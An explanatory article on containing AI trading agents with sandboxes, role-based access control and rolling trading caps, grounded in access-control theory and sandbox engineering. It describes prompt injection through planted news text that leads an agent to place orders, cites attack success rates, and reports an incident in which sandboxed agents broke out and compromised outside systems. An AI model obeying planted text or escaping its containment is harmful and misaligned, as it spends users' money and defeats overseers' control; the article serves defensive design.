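# Sandboxing and role-based access control for AI agents, with trading limits as the main example

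## What sandboxes, roles and limits do for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can cause actions as well as text. Agents now run code, move files and place share orders with real money. Sandboxes, role-based access control and trading limits are three ways to limit what they can do. A sandbox restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Role-based access control (RBAC) restricts what an identity, such as a user account or an agent's login, may do. A trading limit restricts the size, total or kind of an agent's trades, or the losses from them. Engineers devised sandboxes and roles for ordinary programs and human staff, well before anyone considered letting a language model trade. Trading is a convenient example for all three controls because trades and much of the harm they can cause are measured in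 dollars.

### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text, and other software turns some of that text into action. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the arguments it takes. When the model's output contains a structured request to use one of them (a tool call), that software runs the matching code and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

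OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps. The application sends a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes code on its own side, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. Anthropic, however, runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, and the developer usually learns of these operations only after they finish. A developer can therefore add a check before any code their own software runs, but has to rely on the provider's checks for the rest.

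*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes tools that only read, such as those that search the web or open a file, from tools that change something, such as those that send an email or run a command. It also notes that a programmer fixes most of a conventional program's sequence of operations in advance, whereas an agent's model chooses each step as it goes, partly based on what it has just read. It is therefore possible to list an agent's tools, but not to work out all its future actions from its code.

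Most tools that matter also need a credential, which the *credential* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". In practice this is a password, a login token or an API key (a long secret string that one program presents to another). The surrounding software can attach the credential itself, so that the model never handles it. Kim and colleagues describe vaults that work this way, but they also found that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys unencrypted in the program's settings. Either way, the service receives a request with a valid key, and the key is equally valid whether a person, a script or a misled model composed the request.

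### One stock order, from request to result

Robinhood, an American retail broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect outside agents to a dedicated account. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI programs to other services. One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a stock, ticker ROAR, every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. Here is roughly how such an order would travel, with tool names taken from Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*.

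1. The user's software sends the model the instruction and the list of tools. Whoever configures that software can leave tools off the list, and an agent without an order tool has no ordinary way to place an order.
2. The model calls `get_equity_quotes`, and the software fetches the price. The agent may also read news pages. Software can filter this material before it reaches the model, though this is also where hostile text comes in.
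3. The model may call `review_equity_order`, which simulates the order and returns warnings. A warning that goes back to the model is advice. It stops nothing by itself.
4. The model writes a call to `place_equity_order`. Before passing it on, the user's software can compare the stock and the amount with fixed rules, or show the order to the user and wait for approval. Robinhood cautions that an agent told to act without approval can trade without confirmation.
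5. The request leaves the machine. A sandbox around the agent's program can allow traffic to the broker's address and to no other.
6. The request reaches the broker with its credential, and the broker can check which accounts and actions that credential covers. At Robinhood the agent can read all of the customer's accounts but trade in only one of them, and it can place only "long" stock orders, which exclude bets on a falling price.
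7. The broker can check the amount. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the agent can use only the money the customer has deposited in the separate account.
8. The order goes to the market and the result returns to the model. The agent can still cancel an order that remains open, and the customer can disable the agent at once, as Robinhood (2026) promised at the launch. Neither step reverses a purchase that has gone through.

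The rule check in the user's software, the approval screen, the network filter and the broker's own checks are all enforcement points, which sit outside the model and allow or refuse an action before it takes effect. NIST's *Glossary* for its guidance on network security splits this job between a policy decision point, which applies the rules to reach a decision, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision when a request arrives. The two can sit on different machines. A correct decision is of little use if an order can reach the market without passing through the enforcement point. For this reason, Kim and colleagues list complete mediation, the checking of every access to a sensitive resource, among the principles that agents inherit from older systems.

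### Reach, permission and amount

A sandbox limits what a program can reach. One of the definitions in NIST's *Sandbox* entry goes back to a bulletin of March 2000 and gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that a web page could run on a visitor's computer without access to the visitor's files. The user did not have to trust the applet's author. An agent's program calls for the same treatment even if its author is trustworthy, because nobody can predict everything the model will write.

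RBAC controls what users and agents may do by attaching permissions to roles. They get permissions only through the roles they hold. According to NIST's *role-based access control (RBAC)* entry, a role typically reflects the permissions needed for a defined function in an organization. A brokerage firm might let an "analyst" role read prices and positions, a "trader" role also place and cancel orders, and a "treasurer" role withdraw money. A firm with forty trading agents can then change what all of them may do by editing one role. Many products for individual customers more simply attach permissions directly to a key. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken offers a browser login that stores a key with no withdrawal rights.

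How much may it do? Here a limit applies: at most $500 in one order, say, or at most $2,000 in a day.

Sandboxes, roles and limits overlap a little. A ban on options trading, for example, could be a missing permission or a limit on the kind of trade. But none of the three can replace the others. Suppose an agent runs in a tight sandbox whose only open connection leads to the broker. The agent needs that connection to trade, but it can use the same connection to request a price, buy shares or withdraw the entire balance. A filter that checks only the destination allows all three, so blocking just the withdrawal requires a permission check. If the agent has the trader role, without the right to withdraw, the same permission still covers a $100 order and an order for everything in the account. Blocking only the larger order requires a limit. But if the agent runs on the customer's laptop with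 no sandbox, the $500 cap doesn't stop it from sending the customer's tax return to a stranger, because the cap applies only to orders.

The controls also depend on one another. Alpaca, a broker that serves software developers, publishes a server that connects agents to its accounts. According to Alpaca's package page, the server trades with simulated money by default. Switching to real money requires live keys and a change to one setting, both made in the user's configuration. The default is sensible, but such a setting limits the agent only while the agent cannot edit the configuration, so the sandbox must prevent those edits.

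The principle of least privilege guides how tight these controls should be. NIST's *least privilege* entry describes it as restricting the privileges of users, or of processes acting for them, to the minimum their assigned tasks require. An agent that buys $100 of one stock on bad days needs a price tool, an order tool and perhaps a way to look up its past orders. Alpaca's server offered 43 functions in November 2025, including closing every position in the account and exercising options, and it enables all of its tools unless the user narrows the selection. Under least privilege, the user would switch most of them off. But people want agents precisely for tasks they have not fully specified, and the minimum for such a task is hard to state. Kim and colleagues list dividing an agent into least-privilege parts as an open problem, and note that complicated settings lead even technical users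 to grant too many privileges.

*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025), a review of the literature on agents and multi-agent systems, proposes building such controls into agents under the name "governance-aware architectures". The design, the last of the review's ten proposed remedies, combines role-based access control, sandboxing and identity resolution, meaning a reliable way to establish which agent did what. It is meant to keep agents within their scope and to let people audit or revoke their decisions. The proposal is one paragraph long, and Sapkota and colleagues did not build or test such a system, so the review is a source for the idea but not evidence that it works.

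The same review also uses the word "role" in a different sense from the one in RBAC. In systems such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, agents take on professional roles like chief executive, software engineer or reviewer, which describe the job each agent is meant to do. A model told that it is a reviewer can still edit the file under review if the software around it accepts the edit, whereas an access-control role removes that ability.

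### An instruction and an enforced rule

Suppose the customer worries about large orders. One option is to write "never trade more than $500" in the prompt, and another is to have the software that forwards orders compute the value of each one and refuse any above $500. Both give the same result when the model follows the instruction, but other text in the conversation may affect whether it does. The software limit works whatever the model has read, provided that the check is correct and every order passes through it.

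In a prompt injection, somebody plants text in the material an agent reads, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job application with hidden text that tells the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. For a trading agent, the planted text might be in a news article or a forum post about a stock. CyberScoop quotes a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". The customer's $500 instruction and the attacker's sentence arrive in the same stream of text, and only the model's training helps it tell them apart.

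NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is misled into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The misled trading agent fits this description because the attacker has no key to the account but can get the agent to trade with its own valid key, which the broker will accept.

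Instructions in a prompt do have some effect. *AIRGuard* (2026) compares a guard that inspects an agent's tool calls with the same policy written into the prompt. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time without the policy, 17% with the policy in the prompt, and 4% with the guard running outside the model. However, the guard also lowered the paper's utility score from 86% to 75% and was overly defensive in 6% of cases. That trade-off might not be worthwhile for a bot that sorts email, but it looks worthwhile for one that spends money.

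Compliance with a prompt also shifts with its wording. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports how often models called a tool named `delete_all_files`. With a fixed set of prompts, OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, did so in 96% of trials under a permissive policy and 40.5% under a restrictive one. The user's request changed along with the policy, so the drop cannot be attributed to stricter instructions alone. With newly worded prompts, the rate fell to zero under both policies. Claude Sonnet 5 never made the call in 800 trials, which is reassuring for those prompts but does not guarantee the same result on others an attacker might try.

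Even an attack that rarely works is likely to succeed eventually if it is repeated enough. If each attempt to talk a model past its instruction has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues more generally that instructions and similar safeguards rely on the model being unlikely to obey an attacker, which offers less protection as attempts accumulate. An external check instead fixes the set of permitted actions, and that set stays the same even if the attacker controls the model completely.

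This holds only if the check is outside the model. Kraken's server for agents requires an acknowledgement before certain risky calls, and some client programs can ask the user for it. With clients that cannot, the call goes ahead if the model itself sets the acknowledgement to "true", so the requirement works only as an instruction to the model. Kraken tells users of those clients to rely on the client's own approval prompt instead.

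A boundary also does not prevent harm from the actions it permits. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports tests of an external monitor with two small open models. The monitor let through 2 of 156 attacks with one model and 12 of 156 with the other. All the successful attacks were on a single task, in which they falsified content without taking any action that the policy forbade. The monitor determined which attacks could succeed, but how often they succeeded still depended on the model. Similarly, a $500 per-order cap would let an agent buy $499 of a worthless stock that a planted article recommended, and do so twenty times, for a total of $9,980. A rolling cap, which counts all orders within a moving time window, would stop the purchases sooner but would still allow the first one.

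## What access-control theory says can be enforced

A role check accepts or refuses an order based only on who is asking and for what. A rolling cap also depends on earlier orders, so the software that applies it has to keep a record of them. Much of access-control theory concerns gaps of this kind, between what a rule requires and what the software enforcing it can observe and stop. Computer scientists worked out the main results between the early 1970s and the early 2010s, for shared mainframes, company databases and downloaded programs. Most of these results carry over to agents, because few depend on what kind of program makes the request.

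### The role model in symbols

In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) traced the idea of roles to early multi-user computers and defined a family of formal models for it. In *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) found that there was still no single authoritative definition and proposed one. According to NIST, the American standards bodies adopted the proposal in 2004.

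The core of the model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. A permission allows an operation on an object, such as placing an order in a particular account. A session is one stretch of activity by one user, who may switch on only some of their roles. The following relations and functions connect the sets.

- UA ⊆ U × R is the user assignment. If (u, r) ∈ UA, user u holds role r.
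- PA ⊆ P × R is the permission assignment. If (p, r) ∈ PA, role r carries permission p.
- user(s) is the one user to whom session s belongs.
- roles(s) is the set of roles active in session s. The user must hold all of them, so roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}.

A session s may exercise a permission p if and only if some role r in roles(s) has (p, r) ∈ PA.

Roles reduce the number of assignments to maintain. If 40 agents each need the same 25 permissions, assigning them directly takes 1,000 entries, while using a role takes 40 entries in UA and 25 in PA. Sandhu and colleagues point out that a role connects a set of users to a set of permissions, whereas a group, such as one on a mailing list or file server, is typically just a set of users.

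An agent with its own login is another member of U, and sessions can limit which of its roles are active at a given time. Suppose it holds an "analyst" role for reading and a "trader" role for placing orders. If only the analyst role is active while it reads the morning's news, a sentence planted in an article cannot produce an order. But in the standard model the user chooses which roles to activate, and this protection fails if the agent can activate the trader role itself after reading the planted sentence. The software around the language model therefore has to choose the active roles.

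### One role proposes, another approves

Roles on a trading desk overlap, since everybody needs to read prices. A role hierarchy handles this with a partial order on R, where r inherits every permission of r′ if r ≥ r′. The access rule now lets session s exercise p if s has an active role r such that r ≥ r′ for some role r′ with (p, r′) ∈ PA.

A trading desk might have three roles: analyst, proposer and approver. An analyst can read prices and positions. The other two roles inherit the analyst's permissions, and a proposer can also draft orders, while an approver can also release drafted orders to the market. Every order must involve two parties, a requirement called separation of duty, which can be static or dynamic.

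Static separation restricts who may hold the roles. UA may not contain both (u, proposer) and (u, approver) for any user u, which an auditor can confirm by reading the assignment table. Dynamic separation restricts which roles may be active together. A user may hold both roles, but no session s may have {proposer, approver} ⊆ roles(s). Dynamic separation suits a small desk where people cover for one another.

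As written, though, the dynamic rule lets a user draft an order in one session, close that session, open another as approver and release the same order. Preventing this takes a rule about each order o, approver(o) ≠ proposer(o), and therefore a record of who drafted each order, which neither UA nor PA contains. In a role hierarchy, a "head of desk" role senior to both others inherits the permissions to draft and release orders, so the separation rule has to count inherited roles, or the desk has to do without that role.

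Agents add a further difficulty because the access-control model distinguishes users only by identity. Two agents that share an API key count as one user, while two with separate keys count as two, even if they run on the same language model and read the same web pages. Separation of duty assumes that a second user brings a second judgment, so somebody has to make sure that this is true of the agents.

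This reasoning is older than RBAC. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "separation of privilege" among eight design principles and credits the observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham. A lock that takes two keys is more robust than one that takes one key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons.

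### Conditions on the enforcement point

A role table is only data, so some software must consult it at the right moment. The classic account of that software is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defenses had tried to keep outsiders off the machine, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. An AI agent that has a code tool and reads text from strangers is in much the same position as that user.

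The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorized uses. Anderson set three conditions for it.

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the monitor, the monitor's verdicts are worthless.
2. The system must always invoke it. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
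3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check for most of the operating system, even when that code was working on a user's behalf. So the system did not always invoke the monitor. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

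Those tests also show why the size of the enforcing code matters. Anderson put little weight on "tiger teams", groups that attack a system to look for flaws, because a failed attack doesn't show that the system is free of them. Likewise, a trading agent that has resisted a thousand attempted injections may still have a flaw that none of them found. Confidence in a limit has to come from inspecting the code that enforces it, which is feasible for a short function that compares an order with a number, but not for a language model.

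The second condition is the easiest to overlook. A developer might put a $500 cap in the code behind the tool that places orders. But an order isn't checked against that cap if it goes through another function, such as the one on Alpaca's server that closes every position.

*Principles*, a set of lecture slides on computer security (Levchenko, 2017), reproduces the page on which Saltzer and Schroeder explain their principles, several of which add detail to Anderson's conditions. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small and simple, because normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths. "Open design" means that protection should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, so a trading cap should still work when the attacker knows the exact figure. "Complete mediation" matches Anderson's second condition, and it also means being suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of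 an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. With a trading cap, every order makes the earlier result out of date.

"Fail-safe defaults" means refusing any access that hasn't been explicitly permitted, as an allowlist does. Saltzer and Schroeder justify this on the grounds that mistakes are easier to notice. If somebody leaves a legitimate stock off an allowlist, the agent's order fails and the user complains, whereas orders for a dangerous asset missing from a blocklist go through and nobody may notice.

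### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when the next step would break the rule. Firewalls, operating-system checks and nearly every limit on an agent's tool calls work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

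An execution is the sequence of steps in one run. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three requirements.

1. The rule judges each execution by itself, without comparing it with other possible executions.
2. If an execution has already broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
3. Every execution that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

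Rules of this form are safety properties, which informally state that some bad thing never happens. In access control, the bad thing is a single forbidden operation. A guarantee that a customer who pays will eventually receive the service is not a safety property, because the service might still arrive after any wait, so the monitor can never declare a violation.

The reason a monitor cannot enforce an information-flow policy is different. Suppose an agent reads a confidential client memo and then buys a stock. Whether the memo influenced the purchase depends on what the agent would have bought without it, which cannot be determined from a record of a single run. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule instead, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and blocks all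 messages in the second. This prevents the leak but also blocks messages unrelated to the file. In the extreme case, a monitor that permits nothing enforces every safety property but also prevents all useful work.

Schneider noticed that the three requirements are necessary but not sufficient. A rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, yet no monitor can enforce it, because a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) developed this remark into a general theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. In one of their examples, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure by observing the failure, counting clock ticks and blocking logins. In another, it cannot enforce a rule requiring delivery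 within three time units of a request, because the violation occurs at a clock tick, which the monitor can observe but not prevent.

Like clock ticks, price movements in trading are events that the monitor can observe but not prevent. The table applies the two theories to rules a customer might want.

| Rule for a trading agent | Can a blocking monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No options trades | Yes | The violation is itself an order, which the monitor can refuse |
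| No new orders after the day's loss reaches a set level (a loss halt) | Yes | The monitor observes the loss and blocks what follows |
| The account never loses more than a set amount | No | Prices can fall while the agent does nothing |
| The agent sells any holding within a minute of a 10% fall | No | The monitor can block orders but cannot make the agent place one |
| No order depends on confidential information | Only through a stricter rule | The answer depends on what the agent would have done otherwise |

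A stop-loss lies outside this class of mechanism because it places an order of its own. Basin and colleagues mention later models of enforcement that can insert actions as well as block them, and a broker that sells on the customer's behalf works this way. The broker still cannot control the sale price.

Schneider observes that monitors running together enforce all of their rules, so an order goes through only if every monitor accepts it. A firm can therefore build and check its sandbox, its role table and its limits separately. Schneider also warns that a formal rule covers only what its terms cover. The rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way the program can send one, and some of those may lie deep inside the system.

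### A rolling cap as a rule with memory

Let L be the most that an agent may trade within any window of length W. Write vᵢ for the value of each accepted order and tᵢ for its time. The monitor accepts a new order of value v at time t if and only if

v + Σ vᵢ ≤ L, where the sum covers all accepted orders i with t − W < tᵢ ≤ t.

This is a safety property, because once the total of accepted orders within a window exceeds L, no later event can undo the violation. It also passes the stricter test of Basin and colleagues. As time passes, old orders drop out of the window and the total can only fall, so only a new order can cause a violation, and the monitor can refuse that order.

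A role table cannot express a cap of L on the total value of an agent's orders within a time window. Suppose an agent with no orders in the window submits one worth v, where v is greater than L/2 and no greater than L. The monitor must accept it. If the agent then submits an identical order in the same window, the monitor must refuse it, because the total of 2v exceeds L. But the session, its active roles and the requested permission are the same both times. RBAC's access rule has no other inputs, so it must give the same answer to both requests. Adding a permission for "orders up to v" does not help, since both orders have the same size.

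One could take the trader role away from the agent whenever its total for the window reaches the cap, and return it later. This works, but a separate program then keeps the total and edits the role table, and that program, rather than the table, enforces the cap.

To enforce a rolling cap, the monitor must store more than a running total, because it has to know when each order leaves the window. Schneider describes a rule about a running sum that needs more and more storage as the program runs, but he expected modest storage to be enough for rules that matter in practice. The rolling cap fits that expectation, because if the smallest possible order is worth m, the window never contains more than L/m accepted orders. A simpler monitor could keep hourly totals and count each hour in full until all of it has left the window. It would never let the agent exceed the cap, but it would sometimes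 refuse an order that the exact rule allows.

Applying the formula also requires some decisions. The value of a market order is only an estimate until the trade takes place, so the monitor should use an upper bound. If the monitor adds an order to the sum only after the exchange has filled it, an agent can submit several orders in quick succession and each will be checked against the old total. The monitor therefore has to reserve the amount when it accepts the order. The sum also has to cover everything the customer wants to limit, because two agents with separate caps of L can trade a total of 2L.

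### Deciding by attributes

Attribute-based access control is one way around the limits of the role table. It bases each decision on facts about the requester, the action, the object and the circumstances, and a role is just one fact about the requester. A rule for a trading agent might accept an order if the agent's role is trader, the stock is on the allowlist, the market is open, and the order's value plus the recent total is at most L.

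Attributes also help when a firm would otherwise need many roles. A firm that distinguishes five jobs, four types of asset and three sizes of order may need 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 roles to cover every combination, whereas an attribute rule can refer to job, asset and size directly. However, it is harder to tell what an attribute rule permits. An auditor can list everything a role permits, but what an attribute rule permits may change between ten o'clock and noon.

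The rule above reads the recent total as an attribute, so enforcing the rolling cap still requires some component to track past trades and keep that total correct and up to date. If the total is updated only once an hour, the agent can exceed the cap many times over between updates. An attribute such as "purpose of trade: hedging" adds no protection if the agent fills it in, because a misled agent can also enter "hedging".

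### The confused deputy

One kind of failure can still occur when the roles, attributes and cap are all correct. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in SYSX, so the engineers let it write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were stored there too.

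A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked whether the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, found that it did, and allowed the request. The compiler then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found no faulty component. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and the access check gave the correct answer. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own right to SYSX and the rights of the user who ran it, and could not state which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and the conditions for opening a file had by then grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

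Prompt injection can cause the same problem, with the customer's account in place of the billing file. Suppose that in one case the customer asks the agent to buy $100 of ROAR. In another, the customer asks for a summary of the news, and a planted sentence in an article gets the agent to buy $100 of ROAR. Both orders reach the broker from the same session, with the same active role, permission, value and recent total. A check that uses only these inputs cannot refuse the attacker's order without also refusing the customer's. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity that receives authorizations and describe it as the unit of accountability. The agent is the principal in both cases, and whoever wrote the planted sentence is not represented in the system.

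Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves the holder's right to the object named on it. The engineers would have given the compiler a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would have given it one for the output file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have passed one on. In trading, the customer's request would create a ticket for buying up to $100 of ROAR. A request for a news summary would create no ticket for orders, so the planted sentence could not make the agent place one. Some agent products now offer per-task permissions, which follow this idea.

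*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that capabilities are fundamentally different from access lists. But a capability helps only to the extent that the task fixes the action in advance. If the customer tells the agent to read the news and buy whatever looks cheap, the capability has to cover every stock the agent might choose, including one named in a planted article.

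Separation of duty has a similar problem. If an approver agent checks the proposer's order by reading the same article, the same sentence may mislead it. Approval works best when it comes from a person, or from a program that looks only at the order.

### Whether to treat the model as untrusted

Designers can defend against the confused deputy problem by limiting what the deputy can do or by making it harder to confuse. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on each approach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it.

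The argument starts from the fact that attackers repeatedly got past attempts to make image-recognition models themselves resistant, and have continued to do so with language models with little extra effort. The kernel, the core of an operating system, checks the requests of the programs it runs without assuming that they are well behaved. In the same way, the paper makes no assumption about whether the model is honest, competent or resistant to manipulation. If the monitor blocks a forbidden action, no security violation has occurred, whether an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned goal prompted the attempt. The monitor must also withstand any attack from the model it confines.

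In support, the paper analyzes eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code, and names the security principles that each one violated. In Claude Code, for example, the approval step did not cover one command that could reach the network. The analysis shows that the principles describe the failures well, but it is a retrospective study of selected cases, so it gives only weak evidence that applying the principles would have prevented the attacks without unacceptable drawbacks. The classification also reveals a difficulty, because insecure information flow appears in all eleven cases and, by Schneider's theorem, an ordinary monitor can prevent it only by enforcing stricter rules.

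The paper acknowledges that information flow is hard to track through a language model. A system tracks the flow by attaching labels to data and carrying them along. A language model mixes everything in its input, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries every label from that input. Soon all the data has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

Writing the policy is harder still. A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can request fixed permissions, but an agent is given its task in ordinary language, and the task changes along the way. Somebody has to translate "don't take big risks with my savings" into a rule that a monitor can apply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* divides this into three open problems: defining terms such as "big risk" in terms of the agent's possible actions, checking reliably that the formal rule matches the sentence,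 and limiting how far the rule and the sentence diverge as the task develops. Another language model could do the translation or judge each action directly, but the monitor would then be only as predictable as that model, and an attacker could target both models.

Another objection is that capable models will break out of any enclosure. The paper discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate sandboxes, with some of their usual safeguards switched off for internal training and evaluation, compromised systems at Hugging Face and an OpenAI research cluster without direction from an outside attacker. The boundary that failed was a shared service for software packages. The paper replies that this service violated complete mediation and least privilege, so the incident is evidence against the implementation rather than against containment itself. This diagnosis is fair but offers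 limited reassurance, because any breakout will violate some principle and it is unclear whether people can build a large system that violates none. Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small enough to verify remains hard to meet when containment relies on large general-purpose services.

The main argument for continuing to work on the model itself is that rules cannot express intent. A rule can refer to the size of an order, the stock and the time, but not to whether the purchase serves the customer. The paper itself accepts that words like "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot capture. Of the components in the chain, only the model processes both the customer's request and the article, so only the model can detect that the order is unrelated to the request. Model-level defenses can also cut successful attacks substantially, while external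 controls take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness. On this view, a monitor does not solve the central problem if it cannot tell the customer's order from the attacker's.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that a model's reading of intent varies between runs and that attackers can subvert it. Explicit rules, unlike trained behavior, can be read, compared with a specification, and tightened without losing existing protection. The paper does not reject work on robustness. It recommends that models do the reasoning while independent mechanisms authorize the actions, and it cites systems that already combine the two.

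The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to reduce the chance that an agent is hijacked or the amount it can then lose. Suppose an agent can only buy, under a rolling cap of L per window, and let q be the chance that hostile text takes over its buying in a given window. Fees aside, the expected loss from such purchases is at most qL per window. Training lowers q, a tighter cap lowers L, and halving either one halves the bound. But the worst-case loss over n windows is nL, which does not depend on q. Somebody facing a persistent attacker therefore has reason to care most about L. Somebody who wants an agent to manage a whole portfolio needs a large L and a long list of permitted stocks, and so depends heavily on q being low.

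## How sandboxes for agents are built

Much of what an agent does on a computer happens after the model has finished writing. Suppose a trading agent writes a Python script and asks the surrounding software to run it. That software can inspect the command first, but the command may be only `python average.py`. The script can then open files, connect to other machines and start other programs without another tool call. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, gives this as the reason for enforcing a sandbox through the operating system. Restrictions at that level cover every program in the sandbox, however it started, so they come closer to meeting Anderson's condition that the system always invoke the monitor.

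A program reaches files, devices and the network by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Sandboxes intervene at several points along that path, and engineers usually combine interventions at more than one point.

### Files, system calls and kernels

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts a program's access to the computer's files. Linux systems can use a tool called bubblewrap for this, and macOS has a built-in one called Seatbelt. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, uses them to confine shell commands (the text commands that start programs). By default, a command can write only to the working directory and its subdirectories, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files where other programs keep their credentials. This would stop a script from altering the customer's tax return in another folder,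 but not from reading it, unless the user also blocks reads. The restrictions barely slow the computer down, but users have to run some developer tools outside the sandbox because they don't work inside it.

A system call filter restricts which calls a program can make to the kernel, so hostile code has fewer kernel functions to attack. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, the default filter in Docker, a popular container system, blocks about 44 calls, and operators can write stricter filters. A filter doesn't prevent misuse of the calls it allows, and a program that needs a blocked call will fail.

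A container gives the programs inside it their own view of the files, their own list of running programs and their own network connection. The operator can also cap the container's memory and the number of programs it may start. But *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that all containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel threatens all of them. According to Anthropic, the strength of a container depends on its setup. Containers suit long-running services, but *Sandlock* (2026) says they are too much machinery for a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds.

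gVisor places another program between the container and the kernel. It handles most system calls itself, so hostile code would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor. Anthropic reports almost no slowdown for pure calculation, a twofold slowdown for simple system calls, and a slowdown of up to 200 times for work that constantly opens and closes files. That sounds prohibitive, but an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, puts the extra delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection, against 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a response from the model. A trading agent that mostly fetches prices would hardly be slower, while one that compiles large programs might be.

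A virtual machine gives the agent's programs their own kernel. Full virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory, so many agent sandboxes use microVMs, which omit most of the simulated hardware. Anthropic reports that one of them, Firecracker, starts in under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Prasakis (2026) argues in *SideKernel* that an attacker who takes over the kernel inside the microVM still has to get past the software that runs the microVM before reaching the user's computer.

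The sources disagree on how much stronger virtual machines are than other sandboxes. NVIDIA recommends full virtualization and describes gVisor's guarantees as different and potentially weaker. Anthropic rates both "excellent" if set up correctly, but warns that a virtual machine is only as secure as the software that runs it and simulates its devices. Neither company supports its ranking with a test. Prasakis leaves open how Seatbelt compares with a microVM, because the answer depends on the kind of attack one expects.

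Isolation has other drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that corporate security teams could not monitor Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, because the virtual machine that isolated the agent also kept out their monitoring software. Anthropic now lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but these don't allow live monitoring. Inconvenience may also keep people from using sandboxes at all. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox.

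### The network proxy

The simplest network rule is to allow no connections. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands from its coding agent, Codex, have no network access unless the user turns it on. A trading agent has to reach its broker, so the usual solution is to remove every connection except a channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. The proxy checks each requested hostname against an allowlist and refuses the connection if the hostname isn't listed.

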